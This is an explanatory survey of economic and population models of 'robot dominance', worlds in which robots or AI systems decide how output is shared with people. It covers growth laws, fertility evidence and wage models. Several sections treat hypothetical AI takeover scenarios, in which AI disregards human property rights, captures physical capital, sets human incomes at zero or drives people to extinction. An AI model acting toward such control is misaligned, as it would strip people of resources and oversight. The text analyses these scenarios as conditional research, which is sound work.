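# Models of robot dominance: how dividing resources between people and robots shapes human prospects

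## What a model of robot dominance contains

A model of robot dominance is a mathematical description of a world in which people and robots live off the same output and the robots determine how much each side receives. It is meant to show what would become of people if robots ran production and decided who got the product. In this literature, a robot is any machine or AI system that produces output and needs resources to keep going and to multiply, so software running in a data centre can qualify. "Robot dominance" means only that robots set the division of output. This does not require a war, and robots could outnumber people without dominating them.

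In *Role of Resource Production in Community of People and Robots*, Kotov and Sokhova (2021) present a compact model of a community of people and robots that produces a resource. A mechanism of robot dominance regulates how the resource is divided. They compare two roles for people. Under interchangeability, people and robots can do the same work, so enough robots can replace any number of people. Under indispensability, output falls to zero or stops growing without human work, however many robots there are. They derive several scenarios for civilization, including the extinction of the human population, and conditions for what they call a "more or less prosperous future".

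The model comes from neuroinformatics, the study of information processing in brains and artificial neural networks. It appeared in *Advances in neural computation, machine learning, and cognitive research IV*, a volume of selected papers from a Moscow conference in October 2020. Kotov and Sokhova cite six works, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk, and a Soviet textbook of mathematical biophysics. None is a work of economics, which affects how one reads the model. Biophysicists usually describe populations by rates of growth and decay, while economists asking the same question tend to start from owners, prices and wages.

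The idea is much older than the mathematics. In 1863 Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people to exist, in a passage that *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses as its epigraph. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) supplied the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. As *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) retells the play, the manager of a robot factory promises free goods and an end to poverty, and the robots then destroy humanity. The economist Wassily Leontief used the replacement of horses by tractors as an example in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979). He developed the comparison with workers in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. Smaller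 rations of oats could delay the switch to tractors, he wrote, but only for a time, since tractors keep improving and rations can shrink only so far. Wages have a similar floor. He added that horses would have fared very differently if they could vote. Under robot dominance people are in the position of the horses, without the vote that Leontief's workers had.

Every model of this kind needs four parts: two populations, an account of production, a division rule, and a population response.

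### Populations and production

Models of robot dominance differ in what they count as one robot. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, count each working humanoid machine as one and leave out software agents, factory arms and self-driving vehicles. Lo and Zhao instead count units of computing power, each the fixed amount needed to run one copy of a reference model, so a single large AI system may contain many units. For the same world, one method could give very few robots and the other an enormous number.

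The choice of unit also determines what counts as subsistence, or upkeep, which is the amount of resources one person or one robot needs for its population to stay constant. A person's subsistence therefore includes raising children as well as an adult's own food and shelter, while a humanoid robot's includes electricity, spare parts and a share of the resources needed to build its successor.

Production links the populations of people and robots to the output they live on. In a bakery, for example, machines and bakers are interchangeable if a machine can do everything a baker does, even if one machine does the work of three bakers. But if the ovens can't run without a baker present, the baker is indispensable, and extra machines can't make up for her absence.

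In economics, a marginal product is the extra output from adding one more person or robot. If a fifth baker raises the bakery's daily output from 200 loaves to 230, her marginal product is 30 loaves. In a competitive market, this sets her wage, because an owner who offered much less would lose her to a rival, and one who paid more would lose money on her. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines the wage this way in an economy with both human and artificial labour.

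A worker's marginal product depends on what she has to work with, and so robots can lower it without making her any less skilled. Sachs and colleagues work through a simple case. One good can come either from people using conventional machines or from robots alone. Savers put their money wherever it earns most, so when robots improve, investment moves out of the machines that workers use. Each worker then has less equipment and adds less output. With the size of the workforce held constant, the wage is

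$$w = (1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\Theta}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where Θ is the productivity of robots and ε is the share of income that goes to machines in conventional production. If that share is one third, the exponent is one half, and a doubling of robot productivity cuts the wage by about 29 percent.

A fixed factor is an input that nobody can make more of, such as land or, in the short run, energy, so it limits everybody. In the bakery, the fixed factor is floor space. Once machines fill the room, another one adds little and takes space from the bakers. Fixed factors are why two populations can come into conflict even when both are productive. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) identifies competition for energy, land and minerals as the danger of running two parallel economies on one finite planet.

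### The division rule

How much an economy produces is a separate question from who controls the division of its output. In a model of robot dominance, the division rule sets what share of output goes to people and what share goes to robots. These models differ from ordinary economics most in this rule.

In an ordinary economic model, workers receive their marginal product and owners receive what their property earns. In the model of Sachs and colleagues, people own the robots, so the robots' earnings go to people, mostly retirees. Falling wages can still leave later generations worse off, but a government can tax the capital income of the old and give the money to the young, making every generation better off than before the robots improved. This remedy works because people still control both the property and the government. Other economists, such as Anton Korinek, treat machines as economic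 agents in their own right but also let ownership determine who receives income.

Under robot dominance, people lose control over how resources are divided. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a case in which sufficiently capable AI disregards human property rights, captures all physical capital and sets human incomes as it likes, possibly at zero. The paper leaves this case out of its survey of policies because no tax or benefit would matter in it. A story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar outcome without any seizure. Robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons who promise their earnings to charity, then become the world's main producers and consumers and a majority of its voters. Only a tiny fraction of people still matter economically, as owners of robots.

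In a model of robot dominance, robots divide the resources, but the modeller must still specify how. They might give people a constant fraction of output, only what human work is worth to the robots, or nothing. Saying that robots "decide" need not imply anything about minds. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats a population's preferences as a summary of what its members reliably do, which is enough for the mathematics.

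Under Mohseni's own division rule, people and the AI bargain over one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if people receive too little to sustain their work and institutions. θ covers the range between the two roles that Kotov and Sokhova distinguish, from 0, where people are indispensable, to 1, where the AI does not need them.

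Suppose the AI does not care about people and they cannot threaten it. If it keeps all the resources, it must do without people's work and operates at a fraction θ of its potential. If it gives people a share *x*, it operates at full productivity with the remaining 1 − *x*. Giving people that share benefits the AI only when 1 − *x* is greater than θ. Suppose also that people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that a fifth is enough to keep them working. Both sides can then do better than they would alone only if θ is below 0.8.

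The AI's capability, meaning how much it gets out of each unit of resources, does not affect this condition, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. Capability matters indirectly in Mohseni's argument, which assumes that more capable systems will also be more independent. Bargaining differs from dominance because it leaves people with some say, but this difference shrinks as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum. People then get no more than they could keep if talks broke down, unless their work is worth a larger payment to the AI. What they could keep may well be less than they had before AI existed.

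### How the populations respond

A Malthusian population grows when income per member is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. For example, if someone keeps a garden feeder full, the birds multiply, or others arrive, until each one finds just enough seed. If the owner stops filling the feeder, their number falls again. The name comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus, who described human populations this way.

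Such a process can end in a steady state, in which neither population changes. Suppose that people receive 120 units of output a year, whatever their number, and that each needs one unit to subsist. A population of 100 then has 1.2 units per person and grows, while a population of 150 has 0.8 and shrinks, until both reach 120. If the robots double the allotment, this Malthusian population settles at 240, and each person is as poor as before. For people to prosper, something must stop the population from growing until it absorbs the surplus, and the modeller has to build that in. This is one reason to distinguish survival from prosperity when reading results.

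The two populations may also respond at very different speeds. Lo and Zhao treat one cycle of training and deploying an AI system as a generation, lasting between three months and a year, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one. In their model, AI activity directly raises or lowers human population growth, depending on how much of it helps people and how abundant AI is relative to them. The model is simpler to handle because it has no rule for dividing resources between people and AI, but this leaves open whether people decline for lack of food, land or anything else.

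### Conditional results and forecasts

A model of robot dominance produces conclusions of the form "if these assumptions hold, this follows". In Lo and Zhao's model, for example, if AI systems cannot recover from large failures without human help, a shrinking human population weakens the AI population too. With less AI, people suffer less harm from it, so under these assumptions AI cannot drive human numbers to zero. If AI can recover and grow on its own, human extinction becomes possible. The mathematics cannot determine which assumption will fit the coming decades, because that depends on engineering and politics.

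Zaccone and colleagues fit their growth curve to about ten thousand humanoid robots in 2025 and a billion in 2050. They state that the second figure is a scenario, so their result is conditional, not a forecast. The date at which robots would outnumber people changes greatly with the assumptions. Another result depends less on them: a robot population starts to sustain its own growth once the average robot helps to make more than one successor before it wears out. This condition is more useful than a date because anyone can check it against events as they happen. Zaccone and colleagues also stress that a robot majority would not imply political power or the displacement of people.

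The same caution applies to Kotov and Sokhova's scenarios. They include extinction because some combinations of assumptions lead to it, but its inclusion doesn't indicate how likely it is. They assume robot dominance from the start, so a critic who thinks people will always control how output is divided can accept every step of the derivation but must reject that premise.

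## Describing how the two populations grow and shrink

A model of how people would fare beside robots needs a rule for each population that calculates next year's numbers from this year's numbers and resources. The rule for people largely determines whether extra output leads to more people or richer people, while the rule for robots determines how quickly they can use up the resources they receive.

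### One description for people and machines

Economics textbooks usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which somebody invests. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, drops this distinction. People and machines both absorb resources, both supply work, and both multiply or shrink according to what they absorb. People eat and machines draw electricity, but "the basic economic function is the same", as Korinek puts it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. If *N* is the size of either population this year and *x* is what each member absorbs, next year's population is

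$$N' = G(x)\,N,$$

where *G* is a growth function. Subsistence is the value of *x* at which *G* equals 1.

Korinek measures both populations in efficiency units rather than by headcount, so a better computer counts for more than an old one, and a country that educates its people can have a growing *N* without extra births. The description also doesn't depend on whether robots have minds or who owns them. Korinek (2018) points out in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that absorbing resources does not require consciousness. A server that a company buys, powers and replaces absorbs resources just as a server that owned itself would.

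Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, rearranges the US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018 to estimate how much machines already absorb. Gross domestic product (GDP) was $20.4 trillion at an annual rate. Human consumption was 68 percent of GDP, investment, which Korinek counts as absorption by machines, was 18 percent, and government spending, which people and machines share, was 17 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the United States spent more than it produced and covered the difference with net imports.

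Korinek warns that these accounts severely understate what machines absorb. GDP covers only final goods, so when a company buys electricity for its servers, accountants treat it as a cost of making something else, not as investment. Investment in the national accounts also includes new houses, which people live in, and this overstates the machines' share. The 18 percent is best treated as a rough marker. It also doesn't measure who is in charge, since people and their companies decided on practically all of that investment in 2018.

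The general formula leaves *G* open, and people and machines differ once a modeller fills it in. For ordinary machines Korinek uses the standard law for capital,

$$N_k' = (1-\delta)N_k + X_k,$$

where δ is the fraction of machines that wears out each year and *X* is investment in new ones. If a tenth wears out, investment equal to a tenth of the stock keeps it constant. Doubling the investment doubles the number of new machines. In the 2018 accounts, wear on the country's capital came to $3.3 trillion, not far below the $3.6 trillion of investment, so upkeep took most of what machines absorbed.

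For people, Korinek lists several options. A modeller can fix population growth in advance, or track skills instead of heads, or use a Malthusian law:

$$N_h' = \min\left\{1, \frac{x_h}{s_h}\right\}(1+n)\,N_h.$$

Here *s* is subsistence income and *n* is the rate at which the population grows when everyone has at least that much. If *n* is 1 percent, people at or above subsistence income increase by 1 percent a year, and people at 90 percent of it decrease by about 9 percent. People can't multiply faster than *n* however much they receive, whereas under the law for machines, only the resources they get limit their growth. This difference matters a lot in any model in which robots control the resources.

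### Robots that people build and robots that robots build

The law for capital does not specify who builds it. This matters for robot dominance because a robot population that depends on people to build it is much easier for people to stop. Zaccone and colleagues distinguish "direct" growth, in which a robot can be built even if no other robot exists, from "replicative" growth, in which existing robots help make new ones. Humanoid robot populations grow directly today, while human populations grow only by replication.

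For direct growth, let *a* be the number of working humanoids in billions. The equation is

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (q + r a)\,e^{K a^{\gamma}}.$$

The constant *q* represents the roughly 10,500 robots that factories would build each year regardless of how many are already in use. The term *ra* represents an industry that expands as the number of robots in use grows. Because *K* is negative, the exponential slows growth as that number increases.

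Two figures anchor the curve, the demographer Joseph Chamie's estimate for 2025 and the bank Morgan Stanley's projection of a billion robots for 2050. For the years between, Zaccone and colleagues scale the bank's scenario for the United States up to the world. The curve fits its twelve points very closely, but eleven of them come from Morgan Stanley's forecasts, so the fit mostly shows that the equation is flexible enough to reproduce a forecast.

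Replicative growth is hypothetical, and nobody has data with which to fit it. Suppose each working robot adds *r<sub>A</sub>* new robots a year, counting its contribution to the whole chain from parts to assembly, and a fraction δ<sub>A</sub> of robots retires each year. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\left(r_A e^{K_R a} - \delta_A\right).$$

*K<sub>R</sub>* describes whether robots become more or less productive builders as they become more numerous. The ratio of gains to losses is the production-feedback number,

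$$\mathcal{P}(a) = \frac{r_A}{\delta_A}\,e^{K_R a},$$

and the population grows at the rate δ<sub>A</sub>(𝒫 − 1). Above 1 it sustains its own growth. Below 1 it dwindles unless people keep building.

Suppose there is no feedback and robots last ten years on average, so δ<sub>A</sub> is 0.1. If each robot helps to make 0.08 robots a year, it leaves 0.8 successors over its life and the population shrinks by 2 percent a year. If each helps to make 0.13 robots a year, it leaves 1.3 successors and the population grows by 3 percent a year.

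Feedback can stop growth or start it. For example, robots might compete for scarce parts, so that each one builds fewer successors as their number rises. If each robot has 1.3 successors to begin with and *K<sub>R</sub>* is −0.05, growth stops at about 5.2 billion robots. Positive feedback creates a critical mass. Robots with 0.8 successors each and a *K<sub>R</sub>* of +0.05 die out if they start below about 4.5 billion and multiply if they start above it.

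The threshold at 1 is hard to dispute, partly because any population grows when additions exceed losses. The value of *r<sub>A</sub>* is uncertain, and so is whether robots could do all the work in the chain, which is a question about production. The resources that robots need are also included only implicitly in *r<sub>A</sub>*. The equation has no term for energy, chips or land, although Zaccone and colleagues name energy as something a fuller model should include. To use their law in a model of robot dominance, a modeller would have to make *r<sub>A</sub>* depend on what each robot absorbs, as Korinek's growth function does. Otherwise, the share of resources that the division rule gives robots would not affect their numbers.

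### When robots might outnumber people

The date when robots match people in number depends mainly on how much robots contribute to building more robots. Zaccone and colleagues calculate this date for several cases.

| Who builds the robots | Robots match people in number |
|---|---|
| Only industry organised by people | Not by 2100 |
| Robots too from 2050, adding a net 4% a year, with negative feedback (*K<sub>R</sub>* = −0.05) | About 2100 |
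| The same, without feedback | About 2090 |
| The same, with positive feedback (*K<sub>R</sub>* = +0.05) | About 2083 |
| Robots too from 2035, adding a net 27% a year, without feedback | 2050 |

With human-organised industry alone, the curve reaches about 4 billion robots in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. The case that ends in 2050 is a stress test. For robots to go from 10,000 to as many as there are people in 25 years, their number would have to grow by 73.5 percent every year.

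To see how much such results depend on guesses, Zaccone and colleagues sampled 4,096 combinations of five uncertain inputs: the number of robots in 2025 and in 2050, the year in which robots begin to build robots, their service life, and the feedback. For each combination, they calculated how many new robots each robot would have to build per year for robots to match people in number by 2100, assuming that people stopped building robots once robots had begun to. The median was 0.18, and 95 percent of the results lay between about 0.1 and 0.34. At the median rate, a robot would build roughly two others over its lifetime. Service life had the most influence on the result, because long-lived robots need fewer replacements, and the number of robots in 2025 had the least.

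That last finding is useful because the available counts of humanoid robots differ widely. For 2025, the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of more than 13,000 shipped. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts installations, and Interact Analysis puts production above 20,000. Some of the spread comes from definitions. For example, the federation leaves out consumer and military machines, and production figures may include robots that haven't been sold yet.

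The newest figures, which run to September 2026, are from Counterpoint, which counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter and more than 38,000 since January, as IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports. In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) put first-half shipments at 22,000 and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. A Chinese industry committee counted nearly twice as many for China alone in the same six months, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

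On the path to a billion robots, the equation for direct growth starts from 10,000 robots in 2025 and adds about 24,000 in the first year and about 45,000 in the second. Counterpoint's figures for 2026 are close to that. This only weakly supports the scenario, because the stock would still have to grow more than ten-thousandfold by 2050, and a curve that fits the first two years may not fit the next twenty.

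The robots' uses are more informative than their number. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while use in manufacturing and warehouses was still largely at the trial stage. Many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to train AI models. Very few can have helped build other humanoids, so the production-feedback number is probably near zero today. Counterpoint notes that two American manufacturers, Tesla and Figure AI, plan production lines where robots do some of the work. Data from those lines would be better evidence about self-sustaining growth than another year of shipment figures.

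Counts like these do not measure power. About 1.7 billion motor vehicles were in use worldwide in 2023, for example, but vehicles do not run the world. Zaccone and colleagues distinguish the point at which robots outnumber people from the point at which they do more useful work than people. If one robot did the work of five employees, robots would out-produce the human labour force once they were more than a fifth as numerous. Control over how output is divided is separate from both. Software that allocated a country's electricity might have that control even if no humanoid robots existed.

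### People, income and births

Zaccone and colleagues assume that robots and income don't affect human population. They fit an equation to the United Nations' median projection, which rises from 8.2 billion people in 2025 to 9.7 billion in 2050. After 2050 they use the projection itself, because their equation can only produce growth, while the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. They also sketch a version in which robots raise or lower human population growth, but add that nobody has the data to tell which.

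A simple Malthusian law, which ties population to income, fails for rich countries. Living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, according to NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. If births had kept rising with income, populations would have exploded, but fertility tends to fall as countries get richer. *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023) describes France and the United Kingdom as the most fertile of the six countries it studies, with between 1.7 and 2.0 children per woman over about four decades. Italy and Poland have recently had between 1.25 and 1.45. All four are below the roughly 2.1 a population needs to replace itself without immigration. A modeller who applies a subsistence law to societies like these gets even the direction of income's effect wrong, so Korinek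 describes the Malthusian law as relevant to poorer countries.

Over short periods, births often rise and fall with income, so a loss of income does not necessarily raise them. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) reviews research finding that the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s raised births within marriage and that recessions lower births for a time, although couples make up for some of them later. The effect also depends on whose income changes. In one study the paper cites, better job prospects for men were associated with more births, and better prospects for women with slightly fewer.

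Industrial robots provide a more direct test because they can permanently change people's earnings. These are mostly factory machines that weld, assemble or move materials, not humanoids. Anelli and colleagues compared 741 local labour markets in the United States from 2005 to 2016. No one records where each robot is, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries in 1990 and the later spread of robots through each industry. Because local events might affect both robot adoption and families, they used only the part of the increase in exposure that robot adoption in nine European countries could predict.

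An additional 1.9 robots per thousand workers lowered average income by 4.2 percent. Men's income fell by 5.8 percent. The estimated fall for women, 1.6 percent, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Divorce rose by 9 percent and cohabitation by 10 percent. Births to married women fell by 12 percent and births to unmarried women rose by 15 percent. Because married women had more of the births to begin with, these two changes roughly cancelled out, and overall fertility did not change. Anelli and colleagues suggest that men became less attractive as husbands when their earnings fell, both in absolute terms and relative to women's. Robots therefore changed families considerably in these areas but did not change the number of children, which is the only one of these outcomes that a population model would include.

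Matysiak and colleagues applied a similar method to 135 regions in Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, using data from 2007 to 2017 for Czechia and Poland and from 1997 to 2017 for the other countries. They found a statistically significant effect on total fertility only in Italy, and only at the loosest of the usual significance levels. Each additional robot per 10,000 workers lowered fertility there by 0.00118 children per woman, or about 0.12 for every hundred additional robots per 10,000 workers. In Germany, births fell slightly among women aged 35 to 44. In the United Kingdom, and in Czechia and Poland taken together, births rose slightly among some groups of older mothers. They found no effect in France.

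Six of the 35 estimates behind these findings are significant at the 10 percent level or better. Chance alone would produce three or four, so the pattern is weak. It is somewhat stronger in heavily industrial regions of Germany and the United Kingdom, where robots lowered total fertility. Matysiak and colleagues also expected larger declines where men held most of the factory jobs, but they found the reverse in Germany, France and Italy.

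Neither study supports a Malthusian response, but both deal with low exposure to robots. The United States had only 2.4 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2016, and the people affected still lived in a rich country with wages, property and votes. Comparisons between regions also miss anything that affects a whole country at once. The conditions in both studies were far from those of a population to which robots allotted too little food.

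If human numbers do not follow income, the outcome of a model can change completely, because people then need only a large enough allotment to prosper. In the earlier example, 120 people lived on 120 units a year, and their number doubled after the robots doubled the allotment. If the population instead stays at 120 whatever its income, each person has two units a year. If it shrinks because couples have few children, income per person keeps rising even though the robots give no more.

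People still need a minimum amount of resources to survive. If the robots cut the allotment to 60 units, 120 people can't all live on it, and their number must fall whatever their fertility was. Korinek's capped formula allows for both facts if the modeller sets *n* at or below zero for a rich society. The population then stays level or declines slowly while people have enough, and falls quickly when they don't. Robots need no such adjustment, because any surplus that people don't receive can become more robots as long as somebody or something keeps investing in them.

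Low fertility also makes results about extinction harder to interpret. At 1.3 children per woman, each generation is about 38 percent smaller than the one before, and after five generations fewer than a tenth as many people remain. Nobody knows whether fertility would stay that low for so long. But a model that assumed it did would show the human population shrinking however generous the robots were, and only income per person would distinguish this decline from one caused by robots starving people.

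## Modelling production when robots can replace people

What a person or a robot has to live on depends first on how much the two populations produce together. If people and robots are interchangeable, a modeller can add up their work as a single quantity. A simple production function that does so is

$$Y = T^{\alpha}\,(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha}.$$

*Y* is output and *T* is the fixed factor, which can be pictured as land. There are *L<sub>h</sub>* people and *L<sub>m</sub>* robots (*h* for "human", *m* for "machine"). *A<sub>h</sub>* and *A<sub>m</sub>* measure how much work one person and one robot do, so the expression in brackets is the total amount of work. The two kinds of work are added together because they are interchangeable. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on land. One percent more land raises output by about α percent, and one percent more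 work raises it by about 1 − α percent. Doubling the work on the same land therefore less than doubles output.

In a competitive market the human wage equals the marginal product, which is the derivative of output with respect to the number of people:

$$w = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial L_h} = (1-\alpha)\,A_h\left(\frac{T}{A_h L_h + A_m L_m}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The fraction in brackets is the amount of land per unit of work. Every extra robot makes it smaller and so lowers the wage.

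Suppose α is 1/2, *T*, *A<sub>h</sub>* and *L<sub>h</sub>* are all 1, and each robot does the work of four people. The units are arbitrary, so *L<sub>h</sub>* = 1 could stand for a billion people and *L<sub>m</sub>* = 2 for two billion robots. The wage is then 1/(2√(1 + 4*L<sub>m</sub>*)).

| Robots | Output | Human wage | Share of output that goes to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
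| 2 | 3 | 0.17 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.6% |

Economists call the last column the labour share. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) points out that this share has been roughly constant in industrialised countries for two centuries. A fall like this would therefore break with the whole industrial era. Landowners receive half of output in every row, and the robots, or their owners, receive what is left after land and labour.

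Output in the example grows ninefold while the wage falls by almost 90 percent. If everyone stopped working when there were 20 robots, output would drop only from 9 to about 8.94. Robots that controlled the division of output would therefore lose almost nothing by leaving people out.

### How far the wage can fall

When only people work and their population is Malthusian, wages cannot stay below subsistence in the long run. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from a research group that studies AI trends, argues that this limit disappears once machines can do all human work. The workforce then keeps growing as long as an extra machine produces more than its upkeep.

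In the production function above, a robot's marginal product is *A<sub>m</sub>*/*A<sub>h</sub>* times the human wage, or four times in the example. If a robot's upkeep is 0.2, robots multiply until their marginal product falls to 0.2, which leaves the human wage at 0.05. If a person needs 0.1 to subsist, the wage falls below that level as soon as there are more than six robots. A robot needs twice as much upkeep as a person, but people can't compete with it because its upkeep per unit of work is half theirs.

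Better technology could offset the decline. Tripling the output from the same land and work would return the wage to 0.50 with two robots, but with 20 robots output would have to rise ninefold. Epoch AI considers it plausible that AI will speed up research enough to keep wages stable or rising for many years. It doubts that this can last, because productivity growth of only 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the scarcity of land and energy determines the wage.

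The essay, from January 2025, estimates a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are its author's guesses, which also allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people. The production function does not predict when wages would fall. The argument about physical limits is strong over thousands of years but provides little evidence about the next 20.

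A common objection is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, provided each specialises in what it does relatively well. The principle is true, and people in the additive model can always find some work because the wage never reaches zero. But as Epoch AI notes, the principle doesn't prevent that work from paying less than the price of food.

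### When every other input can grow

The wage falls towards zero in the example only because nobody can make more of *T*. The result changes if the other input is something the economy can build, such as factories and vehicles.

*Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (Hoon, 2019) models output as depending on conventional machines and the combined work of people and "additive" robots, each of which does exactly one person's work. Doubling all the inputs doubles output. Owners can convert conventional machines into robots, or the reverse, at any time and at no cost, so they do this until both earn the same return. Equal returns fix the ratio of machines to combined work, which determines the wage.

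Suppose that output is the square root of the product of machines and work, and that an economy has four machines and one worker. Output is 2 and the wage is 1. A robot would add about as much output as a worker does, while another machine would add only about 0.25, so owners turn 1.5 of their four machines into robots. Output rises to 2.5, but the wage falls to 0.50. If investment later multiplies the total stock of machines and robots by ten, output rises to 20.5, but the wage stays at 0.50, the rental cost of a robot that does the same work. Hoon finds this pattern in general: the wage drops at once and never recovers, while capital and consumption keep growing.

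Free and instant conversion is a strong assumption. Doubling the United States railway network would take years of planning and permits, whereas the world's computing power doubles every few years, as Epoch AI observes. Slow-growing equipment such as railways behaves like land for a while, and during that time the wage could fall further than in Hoon's model.

The economist Pascual Restrepo extends the analysis from one kind of work to many. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from two premises. Computers can do any kind of work, given some finite amount of computing power (compute for short), and the total amount of compute grows without limit. Once computers do all the work on which continued growth depends, output takes an additive form again. If they also do some of everything else, it is

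$$Y = p\left(Q + \sum_i c_i H_i\right).$$

*Q* is the economy's compute and *H<sub>i</sub>* is the number of people with skill *i*. The compute needed to replace one of these people in the most computationally demanding work that she can do is *c<sub>i</sub>*, and *p* is the output that one more unit of compute adds. The wage is

$$w_i = p\,c_i,$$

so a worker earns the value of the compute that she saves. Some people may do work that nobody has automated, but they earn less than this amount, because a higher wage would make automation worthwhile. With no fixed factor, extra compute doesn't reduce the value of the next unit, so *p* settles at a constant level and wages stop falling.

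Software that improves equally at all kinds of work doesn't lower wages, even though it reduces the compute needed to replace each worker. Suppose that one unit of output takes an hour of nursing and an hour of bookkeeping, and that computers need nine units of compute for the nursing and one for the bookkeeping. Ten units of compute then produce one unit of output, so *p* is 0.1. The nurse earns 0.9 and the bookkeeper 0.1. If software halves both requirements, *p* doubles and neither wage changes. If it halves only the requirement for nursing, the nurse's wage falls to about 0.82 and the bookkeeper's rises to about 0.18. Each worker's wage depends on how hard her job is for computers compared with other jobs.

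Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI could do all work. If a representative 1 percent of the workforce moved to a zone without this technology, they would produce 1 percent of what the whole economy used to produce, and the rest of the economy would lose what they now earn. Competitive markets already maximize total output, so the move can't raise it. The group must therefore earn at least as much now as it did before. Individual workers can still lose, though. When progress in software determines how fast work is automated, a worker's pay drops suddenly once computers can do the last of her tasks.

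This result seems to contradict Hoon's, in which wages fall for good. The results differ because workers in Restrepo's model start with only their own skills, while the worker in the example based on Hoon's model starts with four machines, and robots draw machines away from her. Workers in a robot-free zone would have to compete for those machines with owners who now have a better use for them. Restrepo acknowledges the same problem with land and other finite inputs, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of some of them. Since almost all real work needs land, energy or equipment, the reassuring result about total wages is fragile.

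The labour share falls to zero in Restrepo's model even if total wages rise, because it can't exceed people's share of all compute, human and artificial. By the estimates he cites, a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. All the world's computers together perform about 10<sup>21</sup>, the equivalent of between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. People still have far more compute, but computers may eventually reach as many as 10<sup>54</sup> operations per second, and eight billion brains would be a tiny fraction of that.

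### Why growth models disagree about wages

Growth models also include the decisions that determine how many robots and machines exist. Their wage predictions differ largely because of their assumptions about who saves and how closely robots can substitute for workers.

In the model of Sachs and colleagues, people live for two periods, working and saving when young and living on their savings when old. Better robots lower wages by drawing investment away from the machines that workers use, but they also raise the return on savings. Later generations lose on balance if ε/(1 − ε) is greater than the fraction of wages that young people save, where ε is again the share of income that goes to machines in conventional production. If ε is one third, ε/(1 − ε) is one half, which is more than the 30 percent that people save in the simulations, so later generations lose. With these numbers, each doubling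 of robot productivity harms them as much as a 13 percent cut in consumption throughout their lives. The only people who gain are those who worked before the robots improved and retire afterwards, because they earned the higher wages and also receive the higher return on their savings.

Sachs and colleagues also simulate an economy with a second good that robots can't make. When robot productivity rises from 1.25 to 2, wages fall by about a fifth. Output booms briefly, and then every later generation is worse off than it would have been without the improvement. Taxing the old to support the young still remedies this, but requires a tax of about 70 percent on capital income. Further improvements can also reverse the harm without a tax, because robots eventually become productive enough to set off lasting growth that raises wages too.

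*Robots Are Us*, a related model by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, produces a boom before the decline. As Kotlikoff describes it in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, code and physical capital produce the output, and young people either write code or provide a service that only humans can, represented by priests. When an invention makes code last longer, demand for programmers jumps. Wages rise in both occupations, and saving and investment rise too. But as code accumulates, new programmers have to compete with earlier programmers' code. Their wages fall, the young save less, and the capital stock shrinks. If it shrinks enough, output ends up lower than before the invention.

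Both models depend on the assumption that the old spend all their wealth before they die. If parents left their gains to their children, the young would have something to invest even when wages were low. Kotlikoff defends the assumption by arguing that there is hardly any evidence of widespread altruism between generations in rich countries. That defence is insufficient, because a few rich families can sustain capital by reinvesting, although this would not help workers who inherit nothing.

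In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) model an economy of workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, who do all the saving. A fall in wages therefore increases investment, because profits rise and capitalists respond by building more robots and, after a delay, more of the conventional capital that makes work productive.

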